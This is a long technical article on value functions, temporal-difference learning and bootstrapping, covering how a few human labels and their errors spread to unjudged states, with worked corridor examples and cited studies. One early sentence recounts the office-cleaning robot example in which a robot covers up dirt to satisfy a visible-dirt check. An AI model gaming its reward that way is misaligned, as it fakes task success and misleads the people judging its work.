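# How bootstrapped value functions extend a few human judgments to new situations

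## Value functions, temporal-difference learning and human labels

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by reward. The system acts and receives a number for how well things went, and training makes the actions that led to high numbers more frequent. In a video game the number is the score, which the game already computes. Where no score exists, the number has to come from a person, and people can judge only a small share of what a learning system does. A value function is the standard tool for extending those few judgments to the rest. It estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, including situations that no person has looked at.

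*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the shortage of human judgments with an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's reward would be how happy a user would feel after inspecting the office for a few hours. That takes too long to do for every training run, so training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy by covering up the dirt. The paper frames this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system receives its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes (an episode is one run of the task from start to finish) but is judged on its performance across all of them. In one version the rewarded episodes are chosen at random, and in another the system can ask for rewards.

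Amodei and colleagues proposed a very simple first test. A system learns a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but receives reward information on only a random 10% of episodes. The test is whether it learns nearly as fast as it would with that information on every episode. The baseline ignores the other 90%, and they expected it to learn very slowly. One of their suggestions for beating this baseline was to use the episodes without reward information to improve the updates of a value function.

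In *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016) formalized a version of the problem that is closer to how people supervise machines in practice. Reward is available in some settings, such as those with a human supervisor, but missing in others where the system must also do well. A car might learn with reward on closed courses and without it on highways. This looks harder than the 10% test because the judged and unjudged situations may not resemble each other.

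A small number of labels can be enough to train a model well. In *TraPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 4,000 mathematics problems with answers and 12,000 without, and it outperformed the same model trained on 45,000 problems with answers. But those labels were correct answers, not matters of opinion, and the method has no value function.

### States, returns and values

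A state *s* is the situation the system is in. An action *a* is something it can do there, and a policy π is its rule for choosing among actions. After each action come a reward *r*, which is a single number, and a next state *s′*. The return *G* is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later ones shrunk:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a reward's value shrinks with each step back from it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows its effect on a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 for stepping off the bottom end. At γ = 0, only the final step has any value. At γ = 1, going up from the middle square is worth as much as going down, because the system can still reach the goal later, so the values can't guide the choice there. At γ = 0.9, the downward moves from the top, middle and bottom squares are worth 0.81,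 0.9 and 1, so reaching the goal sooner is worth more. Because the designer picks γ, the designer decides how far back from a judged moment the judgment still counts, not the person who supplies the labels.

Two value functions recur throughout the field. V(s) is the expected return from state *s* when the system follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return when it first takes action *a* in *s* and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of an action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better that action is than the policy's average from that state. All three are predictions about a particular policy, so a steep road can have a different value for a careful driver than for a careless one, even when the same judge scores both.

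The Bellman equation ties the value of a state to the values of the states that come next:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E stands for the average over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow. For the best possible policy, whose values carry a star, the average over actions gives way to a maximum:

Q\*(s,a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′,a′)]

The maximum is taken over every action *a′* available in the next state. The long sum of rewards no longer appears in either equation. One reward and the neighbouring values are enough to determine a state's value, which makes it possible to learn values one step at a time.

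### Learning values from experience

Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns the Bellman equation into a correction that the system makes after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". V(s) is the current estimate for the state just left, r is the reward received, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the current estimate for the state just reached. The sum r + γV(s′) is the target. The bracket, target minus current estimate, is the TD error, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error to correct at once. Suppose V(s) is 0.2, V(s′) is 0.8, the reward is 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.72, the error is 0.52 and the new V(s) is 0.46. The estimate more than doubled without any reward because the estimate for the next state was high. Updating one estimate towards another in this way is called bootstrapping.

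Q-learning applies the same idea to actions:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Its target contains the highest estimate among the actions available in *s′*, whether or not the system goes on to take that action.

A Monte Carlo method doesn't bootstrap. It updates V(s) only when the episode ends, moving it towards the sum of the rewards actually received from s onward. Errors in other value estimates don't affect this update, but the sum includes all the randomness in the episode, so the estimates are noisy. Scarce labels are a problem for both methods because both need a value for *r*. An unjudged step leaves one number missing from one TD update, which engineers can fill in several ways, but it makes the Monte Carlo total unreliable for every earlier state in the episode.

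On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy that is producing the data, while off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy from data that another policy produced. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can reuse old logs, including human labels on behaviour the system has since dropped.

A system that learns offline has only a fixed dataset, so it cannot discover that it has overrated an action by trying it, as an online system could. Labels can be scarce offline too. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a small dataset that records rewards and a large one that records only states and actions.

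### Values in a neural network

A table with one entry per state works for the corridor and fails for camera images, where almost no state occurs twice. Function approximation replaces the table with a model, usually a neural network, whose weights *w* serve all states at once. The TD update then changes the weights:

w ← w + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]∇V(s)

The last factor, ∇V(s), is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises V(s) fastest. A few labels can cover a large state space only because all states share the weights, so raising the value of one state shifts the values of others, including states that appear nowhere in the data.

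V(s′), which is part of the target, is computed from the same weights as V(s), so each correction to V(s) also changes its target. Murphy describes the network as "chasing its own tail". When function approximation and bootstrapping are combined with off-policy data, a combination known as the deadly triad, the values can grow without limit.

A common remedy is a target network. Engineers keep a second copy of the network and compute the targets from it instead of from the live network. They either freeze the copy and refresh it periodically from the live network, or update it as a moving average in which the old weights count for about 99.9% at each step. The technique comes from DQN, the deep Q-network that learned Atari games from screen images in 2015, and Murphy classes it as a heuristic. It keeps the targets from changing quickly but doesn't make them more accurate.

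### What a human label can stand for

A human label is any judgment by a person that enters training. Every update above includes a reward term *r*, but whether the person's number belongs there depends on what the person meant. The number could be a reward, meaning how good this step was in itself, or a return, meaning how well the whole stretch went. It could be an advantage, meaning how this step compares with what the system usually does. It could also be a fixed value, meaning the person has already looked ahead and judged the prospects, in which case training should set V or Q to that number directly.

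| Form of label | What it could stand for |
|---|---|
| Score for a single action | Reward, advantage or fixed value |
| Approval or refusal of a proposed action | Advantage or fixed value |
| Intervention, where a person takes over | Negative reward, or a low fixed value for the interrupted action |
| Score for a whole episode | Return |
| Mark of success or failure at the end | Return, or a reward on the last step |
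| Mark of correct or incorrect on one step of reasoning | Reward for that step |
| Preference between two stretches of behaviour | Difference in return, or difference in summed advantage |
| Demonstration or correction | Advantage: the person's actions are at least as good as the alternatives |

Some human labels are easy to interpret. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) have people give one score at the end of each episode, which is naturally read as a return. Marks on reasoning steps are narrower than they look. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that such a mark concerns only whether the step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. For example, a line of algebra can be valid even if the proof it belongs to fails.

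A human's score for a single action is especially ambiguous. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) compare three readings of it: a one-step reward, a yes or no on whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy, and an advantage. They add that, according to behavioural evidence, human trainers do not typically give one-step rewards.

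Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), in which online workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal, scoring each move from −50 to 50. In the last episode, every worker saw the same mediocre first move. Workers whose dog had previously behaved badly gave the move 9.8 on average, while those whose dog had already been performing at that level gave it −18.3. The positive average is only just distinguishable from zero, but the gap between the groups is clear. An advantage can change sign with the dog's history because its baseline moves as the dog improves, whereas a reward that depends only on the state and the action can't.

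TAMER, an early system for learning from human scores, uses labels that can be read as either rewards or values. It learns to predict the trainer's score and takes the action with the highest prediction, without looking further ahead. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the scores as samples of a reward function, then remark that they may equally be samples of Q\*. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) treats the score as a value, roughly equal to Q for the policy the trainer has in mind. The choice makes no difference at γ = 0, where reward and value are the same. It matters a great deal at higher γ, because if the trainer already considered future consequences when scoring, treating the score as a reward counts them twice.

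Preferences have the same ambiguity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example of two stretches of behaviour that each collect a total of −2, though only one is the best possible play from its starting point. People who compare totals should be indifferent, but people who compare regret, meaning how far each stretch falls short of the best possible play, should prefer the optimal one. The paper suggests that most readers probably do. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that the two readings agree when both stretches begin in the same state and run to the end of the task, and actions have predictable results. A wrong reading can therefore do damage when the clips are short and have different starting points.

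### Reward models and value functions

Engineers train a reward model on human labels to predict the reward a person would give. A value function estimates the total future reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes the two by what they evaluate. The reward model scores a whole answer, while the value function estimates how much reward remains from a given point. The reward model's labels are fixed before training begins, but the value function's targets usually come from the system's own recent behaviour and change with it. Engineers often use the reward model's predictions to train the value function, so errors in the first carry over to the second.

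The distinction between reward and value is less clear in language models. The only reward typically arrives after the last word, and designers often set γ to 1, so the return from any point in an answer is the final reward. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, argues from this that a reward model's score for a half-written answer should equal the expected score of the finished answer, which would make the half-written answer's score a value.

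Ordinary reward models do badly on that test. Shown only the first halves of two answers, they picked the better one 48% to 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, although they predicted people's judgments of complete answers far better. Nikulkov added two terms to the training, one pulling each intermediate score towards the final score (a Monte Carlo target) and one pulling it towards the next score (a TD target). Accuracy on half-answers rose to 88.9% in the largest model, and accuracy on complete answers hardly changed. Even the improved score depends on who finishes the answer, because it estimates how good the complete answer will probably be rather than how good the existing part is.

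People's judgments set a value function at only a few states. Its values everywhere else also depend on the discount factor, the policy, the network's shared weights and how someone interpreted the labels. What would make the value of an unjudged state faithful to the judgments people made about other states?

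## How bootstrapping spreads one label, and its errors, to other states

In a table with one entry per state, a reader can follow a label by hand as it reaches states that nobody judged. For example, a system walks along a corridor from square 1 to square 5 and then steps out. A person labels only the step out, giving it +1, and the other four steps count as a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the correct values from square 5 back to square 1 are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.6561.

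### One square per pass

Suppose every entry starts at 0 and the learning rate is 1, so that each update replaces the old value with its target. On the first pass, squares 1 to 4 all have neighbours that are still at 0, and nothing changes until the system steps out of square 5. On the second pass, square 4 has a neighbour worth 1, so its own value becomes 0.9. The label moves back by one square each time:

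| Pass | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With a learning rate of 0.5, square 1 also stays at 0 until the fifth pass, and then it rises to only about 0.02.

Part of the delay comes from the order of the updates. An engineer who stores the episode and replays it backwards, at a learning rate of 1, fills the whole corridor in one pass. Multi-step returns give a similar speed-up without reversing anything. An n-step target contains n observed rewards and then one estimate:

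r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

With n = 2, the corridor takes three passes instead of five. With n = 5, every square's target includes the label itself, so one pass is enough and the method is Monte Carlo, with no bootstrapping.

Eligibility traces blend all these lengths. Each state has a trace, a number that goes up by 1 when the system visits the state and shrinks by a factor of γλ at every later step, where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer picks. Each TD error then corrects all the states at once, in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0.8, the first pass through the corridor gives values of 1, 0.72, 0.52, 0.37 and 0.27, from the last square to the first. Most of these are too low, but further passes correct them. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step method, and setting it to 1 gives the right values in a single pass.

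*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, shows that if the values stay fixed during an episode, a state's Monte Carlo error equals the sum of all the TD errors from that state onwards, each discounted by γ for every step of delay. A Monte Carlo update therefore combines a series of TD corrections and applies them together at the end of the episode.

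### What a label is worth elsewhere

With enough passes, all of these methods end at the same values in the corridor, and a formula gives those values directly. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and let r be the list of expected rewards, one per state. The Bellman equation becomes V = r + γPV, and its solution is

V = (I − γP)⁻¹r

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals the sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, which has a simple meaning. Its entry for two states *s* and *s′* is the expected number of visits to *s′* after starting from *s*, with each visit discounted by γ for every step it takes to get there. If M(s,s′) stands for that entry, then

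V(s) = Σ M(s,s′)r(s′)

where the sum runs over all states *s′*. So M(s,s′) is exactly the weight that a label on *s′* carries in the value of *s*.

The table M is called the successor representation. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, argued that what a system learns about one state should carry over to another according to how similar their successors are, and showed that TD updates can learn M itself. In the corridor, the label's weight in the value of square 1 is 0.6561, which represents one visit discounted over four steps. The person supplied the +1, and the discount factor, the layout of the corridor and the policy determined its weight.

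The values also depend on the policy. If square 3 had a side door that ended the episode with no reward, a policy that took the door half the time would halve the values of squares 1, 2 and 3, to 0.328, 0.365 and 0.405. A policy that always took it would reduce them to 0. In both cases, squares 4 and 5 would keep their old values and the person's label would stay the same.

The value of square 1 therefore depends on the system's behaviour and goes out of date when that behaviour changes. It isn't an estimate of what the person thinks of square 1. As Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021) note in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, the successor representation (here M) describes a fixed policy and transfers well to new rewards. If the person decides that leaving the corridor was bad and changes the +1 to −1, one multiplication by M gives all the new values. But M becomes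 wrong if the system starts using the side door, and the system then has to relearn it.

### A comparison with label propagation

A method from outside reinforcement learning spreads labels with nearly the same mathematics. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, connected data points such as scanned digits in a graph, with stronger links between more similar images. A few points have labels of 0 or 1, which stay fixed. Every other point gets the weighted average of its neighbours, and the solution is

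f_u = (I − P_uu)⁻¹P_ul f_l

Here f_l is the list of known labels and f_u the list of values to find. P_uu holds the probabilities of stepping from one unlabelled point to another, and P_ul those of stepping from an unlabelled point to a labelled one. The formula is the Bellman solution with γ = 1 when the only reward comes from reaching a labelled point, which ends the episode. The value of a point is the probability that a random walk starting there reaches a point labelled 1 before one labelled 0.

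Discounting has a counterpart in *Semi-supervised learning with max-margin graph cuts* (2026), where the walk may fall into a sink at any step and end without reaching a label. This pulls the values of points far from any label towards zero. A discount factor of γ has the same effect on a value function, because it is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step.

The big difference is that links between digits represent resemblance and work in both directions, while links in a value function represent which state follows which, so labels spread only backwards in time. If the person had labelled the step from square 3 to square 4 instead of the last one, squares 1 and 2 would have gained value and squares 4 and 5 would have stayed at 0, however much they looked like square 3. In a neural network, shared weights also let value spread between states that resemble each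 other. Zhu and colleagues warn that similarity graphs are often poor and don't reflect the purpose of the classification, so people should not "fully trust" them. A system can at least observe which state follows which, but these links may not match what the person cares about either.

Label propagation also works poorly when labels are very scarce. In *Poisson Learning*, Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified about 95% of the images correctly with 16 labelled images per digit, but only about 16% with one per digit, which is not much better than guessing. With so few labels, the random walk takes so long to reach a labelled image that its starting point hardly affects which one it reaches. Almost every image therefore ends up with nearly the same values, apart from sharp spikes at the labelled ones.

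But when Calder and colleagues subtracted that common value before choosing a digit, accuracy with one label per digit rose to 85.9%. The labels had affected the other images, but only as small differences on top of a large constant. Value functions for long tasks can show the same pattern when γ is close to 1. A large part of every value is common to all states, while the choice of action depends only on the differences.

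### When few labels favour bootstrapping

TD and Monte Carlo can produce very different estimates from the same few labels. An example in *Temporal-Difference Learning* uses eight short episodes, recast here as eight reports that an assistant writes and a reviewer approves (1) or rejects (0). State A is a step in which the assistant guesses a figure instead of looking it up. State B is a finished report. The reviewer approves six of the seven reports that involve no guessing. The eighth report goes through A and then B, and the reviewer rejects it.

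With γ = 1, both methods value B at 0.75, because the reviewer approved six of the eight finished reports. TD gives A the value of the state that came next, which is 0.75, while Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only report that went through A was rejected.

Monte Carlo's answer fits the data for A perfectly. TD's answer is correct for the most likely model of the process, in which A always leads to B and B earns approval three times out of four. Which guess is better depends on whether a finished report is equally likely to be approved however the assistant produced it. If it is, the state has the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything from the past that matters for the future. If the reviewer checks only the writing, the rejection was bad luck, and 0.75 is the better guess. If the reviewer spotted the guessed figure, the state "finished report" leaves out what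 led to the rejection. More reports would then improve the Monte Carlo estimate, but TD would still give A the same value as B.

Human labels often depend on history, as the scores for the virtual dog did. Bootstrapping will average over that history unless the state includes it.

When the state does contain the relevant information, bootstrapping can greatly reduce the data needed. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) calculates the savings for values stored in a table of states, without a neural network. In its main example, a shop shows each visitor one of 100 versions of a webpage. A few visitors click through to the checkout, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo scores each page by the share of its own visitors who bought. TD multiplies the page's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to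 all 100 pages. If one visitor in ten clicks and one in twenty of those buys, the paper's formula gives TD a mean squared error about one-eighteenth of Monte Carlo's.

The formula gives a number between 0 and 1 that Cheikhi and Russo call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a state *s*, it averages, over the states that can follow *s*, the share of all visits to each one that came through *s*. The average gives more weight to states that *s* often leads to and where the next step is least predictable. With plenty of data, the coefficient is the ratio of TD's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's. A small coefficient means most of the evidence about what follows *s* comes from episodes that never passed through *s*. TD can use those episodes to estimate the value of *s*, but Monte Carlo can't.

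In a simulation with 120 time steps, five possible states at most of them, and 2,000 episodes, TD's mean squared error was about five times lower for the value of a starting state and up to 100 times lower for the difference in value between two starting states. The second gain is larger because TD uses the same estimate for the rest of both paths once they meet, so any error in that estimate cancels out of the difference. This is encouraging for learning from people, since a system choosing between actions needs the differences more than the values.

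If the paths meet only at the end of the episode, TD and Monte Carlo produce identical estimates, so TD gains nothing. The same happens if the state includes too much detail. If "checkout" becomes "checkout, reached from page 37", the system can't pool anything across pages. Adding "contains a guessed figure" to the description of the finished report would correct the value of A, but the assistant would then have to learn about reports with guessed figures from their own labels. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how much detail to include when a system learns its own description of the state.

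*The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) makes a similar case for rare events, with theoretical evidence that methods of this kind are suited to predicting them. But a rare event isn't quite the same as a rare label, because a visitor who doesn't buy is still recorded as a 0, while an episode that nobody judged provides no reward information.

### How label errors grow

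The weights that spread a label also spread its errors, and an isolated error shrinks with distance. If the person gives the corridor's last step 1.1 instead of 1, the value of square 5 rises by 0.1 and that of square 1 by only 0.066.

A consistent labeling error accumulates over steps. If the person scores every step too high by the same amount *b*, every value in a task that never ends rises by b/(1 − γ), because the weights in each row of M add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a bias of 0.1 per label adds 10 to every value.

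If the task never ends, that shift is the same in every state and doesn't affect any choice. If episodes end, the shift does affect choices, because states further from the end have more biased steps ahead of them. A bias of 0.1 on all five steps of the corridor shrinks the gap between squares 5 and 1 from 0.34 to 0.03. A bias of 0.2 reverses the order, so that square 1, the furthest from the end, is worth 1.48 and square 5 is worth 1.2, even though the person still scores the last step higher than any other.

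Errors in the starting estimates are less serious than biased labels because they shrink with repeated updates, while a biased label is part of the target on every sweep, so its effect doesn't fade. If the labels are right but every estimate starts 10 too high, a full sweep of updates at a learning rate of 1 multiplies the error by γ. At γ = 0.99 in a never-ending task, the error falls to 9.9 after one sweep and takes 230 sweeps to drop below 1.

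### Why the training error can look fine

Engineers usually can't measure the value error, which is how far a value is from the truth. They can measure the Bellman error, which is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, or equivalently the TD error averaged over random outcomes. The Bellman error can be much smaller than the value error. If every value is 10 too high and γ = 0.99, the left side of the equation is 10 too high and the right side is 9.9 too high, so the Bellman error is only 0.1. If the extra 10 came from biased labels, the Bellman error is zero, because the values are exactly right for the labels the person gave.

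*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the value error of a state is the sum of the Bellman errors that follow it, weighted by discounted visits, just as its value is a weighted sum of rewards. Bellman errors add up when they have the same sign and cancel out when their signs alternate, so at γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

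Missing data makes this worse. If we remove the labelled last step from the corridor's data and keep the other four, the correct values still satisfy the equation on every remaining step, but so do those values multiplied by ten, zero or minus one, so we can't tell from the data which are correct. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the data lack any step that the policy might reach from the recorded ones, some wrong value function has a Bellman error of zero on every recorded step.

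They then tested how much this matters in practice, using neural networks and five simulated robots that walk, hop or run. The task was to estimate the values of an expert policy from data that the expert, or a noisier version of it, had produced. At noise level 0.1, for instance, the robot took a completely random action 10% of the time and its other actions were slightly off. One method, Bellman residual minimization, adjusts both sides of the equation to shrink the gap between them. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the target still and moves only the left side towards it, much like TD with a target network. The results for the simulated cheetah, with value error as a fraction of the average true value, were:

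| Source of data | Residual minimization: squared Bellman error | Residual minimization: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: squared Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| Noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| Noise 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

As the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, residual minimization satisfied the Bellman equation more closely, but its values became less accurate. Fitted Q-evaluation had a far larger Bellman error but more accurate values on every noisy dataset, for all five robots. Residual minimization can reduce the Bellman error by moving the target, including its estimates for actions that the data don't contain, but this doesn't make the values more accurate.

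Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because the problem also appeared when Fujimoto and colleagues trained each method on one complete episode of 1,000 steps with the cheetah. Residual minimization had the smallest average Bellman error, 0.41, and the largest average value error, 23.39. Fitted Q-evaluation was in between on both, at 0.76 and 8.89. Monte Carlo had the largest Bellman error, 2.76, and the smallest value error, 2.75.

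The Bellman error still has some use as a warning sign. Among value functions trained by residual minimization, a lower Bellman error on the expert's own data went with a lower value error, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.99 across the five robots. On data from the slightly noisy expert, however, all five correlations were negative, between −0.46 and −0.83.

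## How function approximation assigns values to states never visited

The corridor's label could affect a square's value only through recorded steps. With a neural network, a label can also change the values of states that appear nowhere in the data. The size of the change depends on the state's features, which are numbers that describe it, such as the distance to a wall or the output of one unit in the network's last layer.

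The simplest function approximator is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The φ terms are the features of state *s*, and every state uses the same weights *w*.

### Resemblance and bootstrapping together

Suppose a person approves state A, and an engineer trains V(A) to 1. State B has the same features as A, so V(B) becomes 1 too, although nobody has judged B. The data contain a run that goes from D to C to B and breaks off there, with no rewards. C and D share no features with each other or with A and B. TD uses V(B) in the target for C and V(C) in the target for D, so with γ = 0.9, V(C) becomes 0.9 and V(D) becomes 0.81.

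B got its positive value because it resembles the state the person approved, and C and D got theirs by bootstrapping. If the person would have rated B −1, the correct values for B, C and D are −1, −0.9 and −0.81, and the system is heading for a state it should avoid. This mistake can't be detected from the training data, because the model fits the only label and satisfies the Bellman equation exactly on both recorded steps.

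A state that partly resembles a labeled state gets part of its label. Suppose A has the features (1, 0) and B has the features (0.8, 0.6). If the weights start at zero, training on A alone makes them 1 and 0, so B gets 0.8, C gets 0.72 and D gets 0.648. B's share of the label is the dot product of the two feature lists, 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6. If that product were zero, training on A would leave B at its starting value.

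Interference is the effect of an update at one state on the predictions at others. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network without any interference cannot extrapolate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a "generalization dilemma" in which improving one state's estimate can make the estimates of others worse, but can also speed up learning about similar states.

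### Where linear TD settles

A linear model usually has far fewer features than there are states, so no choice of weights satisfies the Bellman equation in every state. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) identifies the approximate solution that TD converges to.

Their answer combines two operations. The Bellman operator T replaces every value with the expected reward plus γ times the expected next value. The result is usually something that the features cannot represent, so the projection Π replaces it with the nearest set of values that they can. The squared distance between two sets of values, V and U, is

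‖V − U‖² = Σ μ(s)[V(s) − U(s)]²

where μ(s) is the share of time that the policy spends in state *s*. TD settles on the values that the two operations together leave unchanged:

V = ΠTV

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that TD with linear features converges to this point with probability 1 if the data come from following the policy itself, no feature is redundant and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The main idea of the proof is that T reduces the distance between any two sets of values to at most γ times what it was and Π never increases it, so applying both repeatedly moves any starting values towards the same point. This works only if both operations use the same μ. With data from a different policy the values can diverge, although newer work, such as *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025), establishes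 stability for some off-policy linear methods.

TD can converge to inaccurate values. The most accurate values the features can represent are the projection of the true values, which Monte Carlo training approaches with enough data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that TD's error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the projection's error, a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. A footnote in their paper gives a tighter factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7 at the same γ. Eligibility traces lower this bound to about 2.4 at λ = 0.9 and to 1 at λ = 1, where there is no bootstrapping. If the features can represent the true values exactly, the projection's error is zero, so TD finds those values at any λ.

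The bound only loosely limits the error at rarely visited states, because the distance weights each state by how often the policy visits it. The value estimate for a state visited once in 10,000 steps could be off by 10 while the overall error was only 0.1. Errors at states the policy never reaches don't count at all.

Visit frequency also determines how much each label counts when labels conflict. Suppose A and B have identical features, a person has given A a 1 and B a −1, and the system visits A nine times as often as B. The best shared value is then 0.8, so B is valued almost as highly as the person rated A, despite its own label of −1.

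A value function can also have a small average error and still rank the states wrongly. Weaver and Baxter (1999), in *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences*, built systems of two and three states in which TD starts from the best policy and converges to a worse one. They also illustrated the problem in backgammon. Their alternative method trains the model on the relative values of the states that a decision could lead to.

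### Leakage across a wall

Features often change gradually where the true value changes abruptly. Penedones, Vincent and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks*, using a simulated agent that wandered at random through rooms and corridors. The network's only input was the agent's two coordinates, which were nearly the same for two points on opposite sides of a thin wall. The researchers trained the network on 100 runs and compared its values with averages over 1,000 simulated runs from each point of a grid.

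One map had two sealed rooms with a reward only in the lower one, so every point in the upper room was worth zero. Monte Carlo training made mistakes in a narrow strip along the wall. TD made the same kind of mistake there and then bootstrapped from it, which raised values well into the upper room. The lower room's values came out too low. Penedones and colleagues call this spread of errors leakage propagation. The data came from the policy under evaluation and the values didn't diverge, so the usual warnings about instability didn't apply.

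They also solved a simplified case exactly. Number the states 0, 1, 2 and so on, leading away from the wall, and make every reward zero, so that every true value is zero. From any state but 0, the agent steps away from the wall with probability *p* and towards it otherwise. Now suppose the approximator can't help giving state 0 a wrong value, α, because state 0 resembles something on the other side. TD then gives state *s* the value αρˢ, where

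ρ = [1 − √(1 − 4p(1 − p)γ²)] / (2pγ)

With p = 0.4 and α = 1, TD assigns the state ten steps from the wall a value of 0.64 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.9. Monte Carlo would leave it at zero. When errors are weighted by how often each state is visited, TD's error at γ = 0.99 is about 2.2 times the best achievable, well within the factor of 7. The error stays within that limit even though the state ten steps away gets most of a value that none of the states actually has.

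Penedones and colleagues explain the effect with a result that Yann Ollivier published in 2018. If the agent makes each step as often as its reverse, TD minimizes the error in the values, weighted by 1 − γ, plus the error in the differences between successive values, weighted by γ. At γ = 0.99, the error in the differences counts 99 times as much. TD therefore leaves the values too high or too low across a whole room if that avoids a sudden jump near the wall.

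*Zero Collapse* (2026) gives a more recent example from a simulated auction, where a bid wins only above a threshold of 5. It examines a single checkpoint from one training run, shortly before the policy failed. The value of a bid should have risen from about 10 below the threshold to about 15 just above it. Instead, the values implied by the critic, the part of the system that holds the value function, dropped abruptly at the threshold. One checkpoint doesn't show how common such reversals are.

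Better features reduced the leakage in the maze. When Penedones and colleagues redrew the coordinates by hand so that points separated by a wall lay far apart, TD's values changed sharply at the walls and its error fell greatly. They then learned new coordinates from the runs alone, without rewards. One method trained a network to predict how many steps apart two states were. Another used successor features, which extend Dayan's successor representation to continuous spaces. Here, these features recorded the agent's average discounted future position. Both methods lowered the error. They had to learn the successor features by Monte Carlo, because TD would have brought the leakage back. Penedones and colleagues do not claim that these methods carry over directly to complex inputs such as images.

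### When TD training makes a network memorize

Leakage is too much sharing between states. In experiments on larger networks, TD training led to the opposite problem, too little sharing.

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured how an update at one moment of an Atari game changed the errors at moments up to 30 steps before and after. When the targets were the fixed values of an expert network, an update also improved the estimates for about ten steps on either side. With Q-learning's moving targets, the improvement at neighbouring moments was more than ten times smaller, so the network behaved rather like a table, in which updating one state's value leaves the others unchanged.

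Their proposed cause is that bootstrapped targets often disagree from one step to the next. In a run with no rewards and γ = 1, estimates of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 make every TD error +1, so an update that raises one state's value along with its neighbours' moves them all the right way. With estimates of 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors alternate in sign, and the same update makes half of the values worse. Training then tends to weaken the connection between neighbouring states. Relying less on bootstrapping helped, as updates at nearby moments agreed more the closer λ was to 1.

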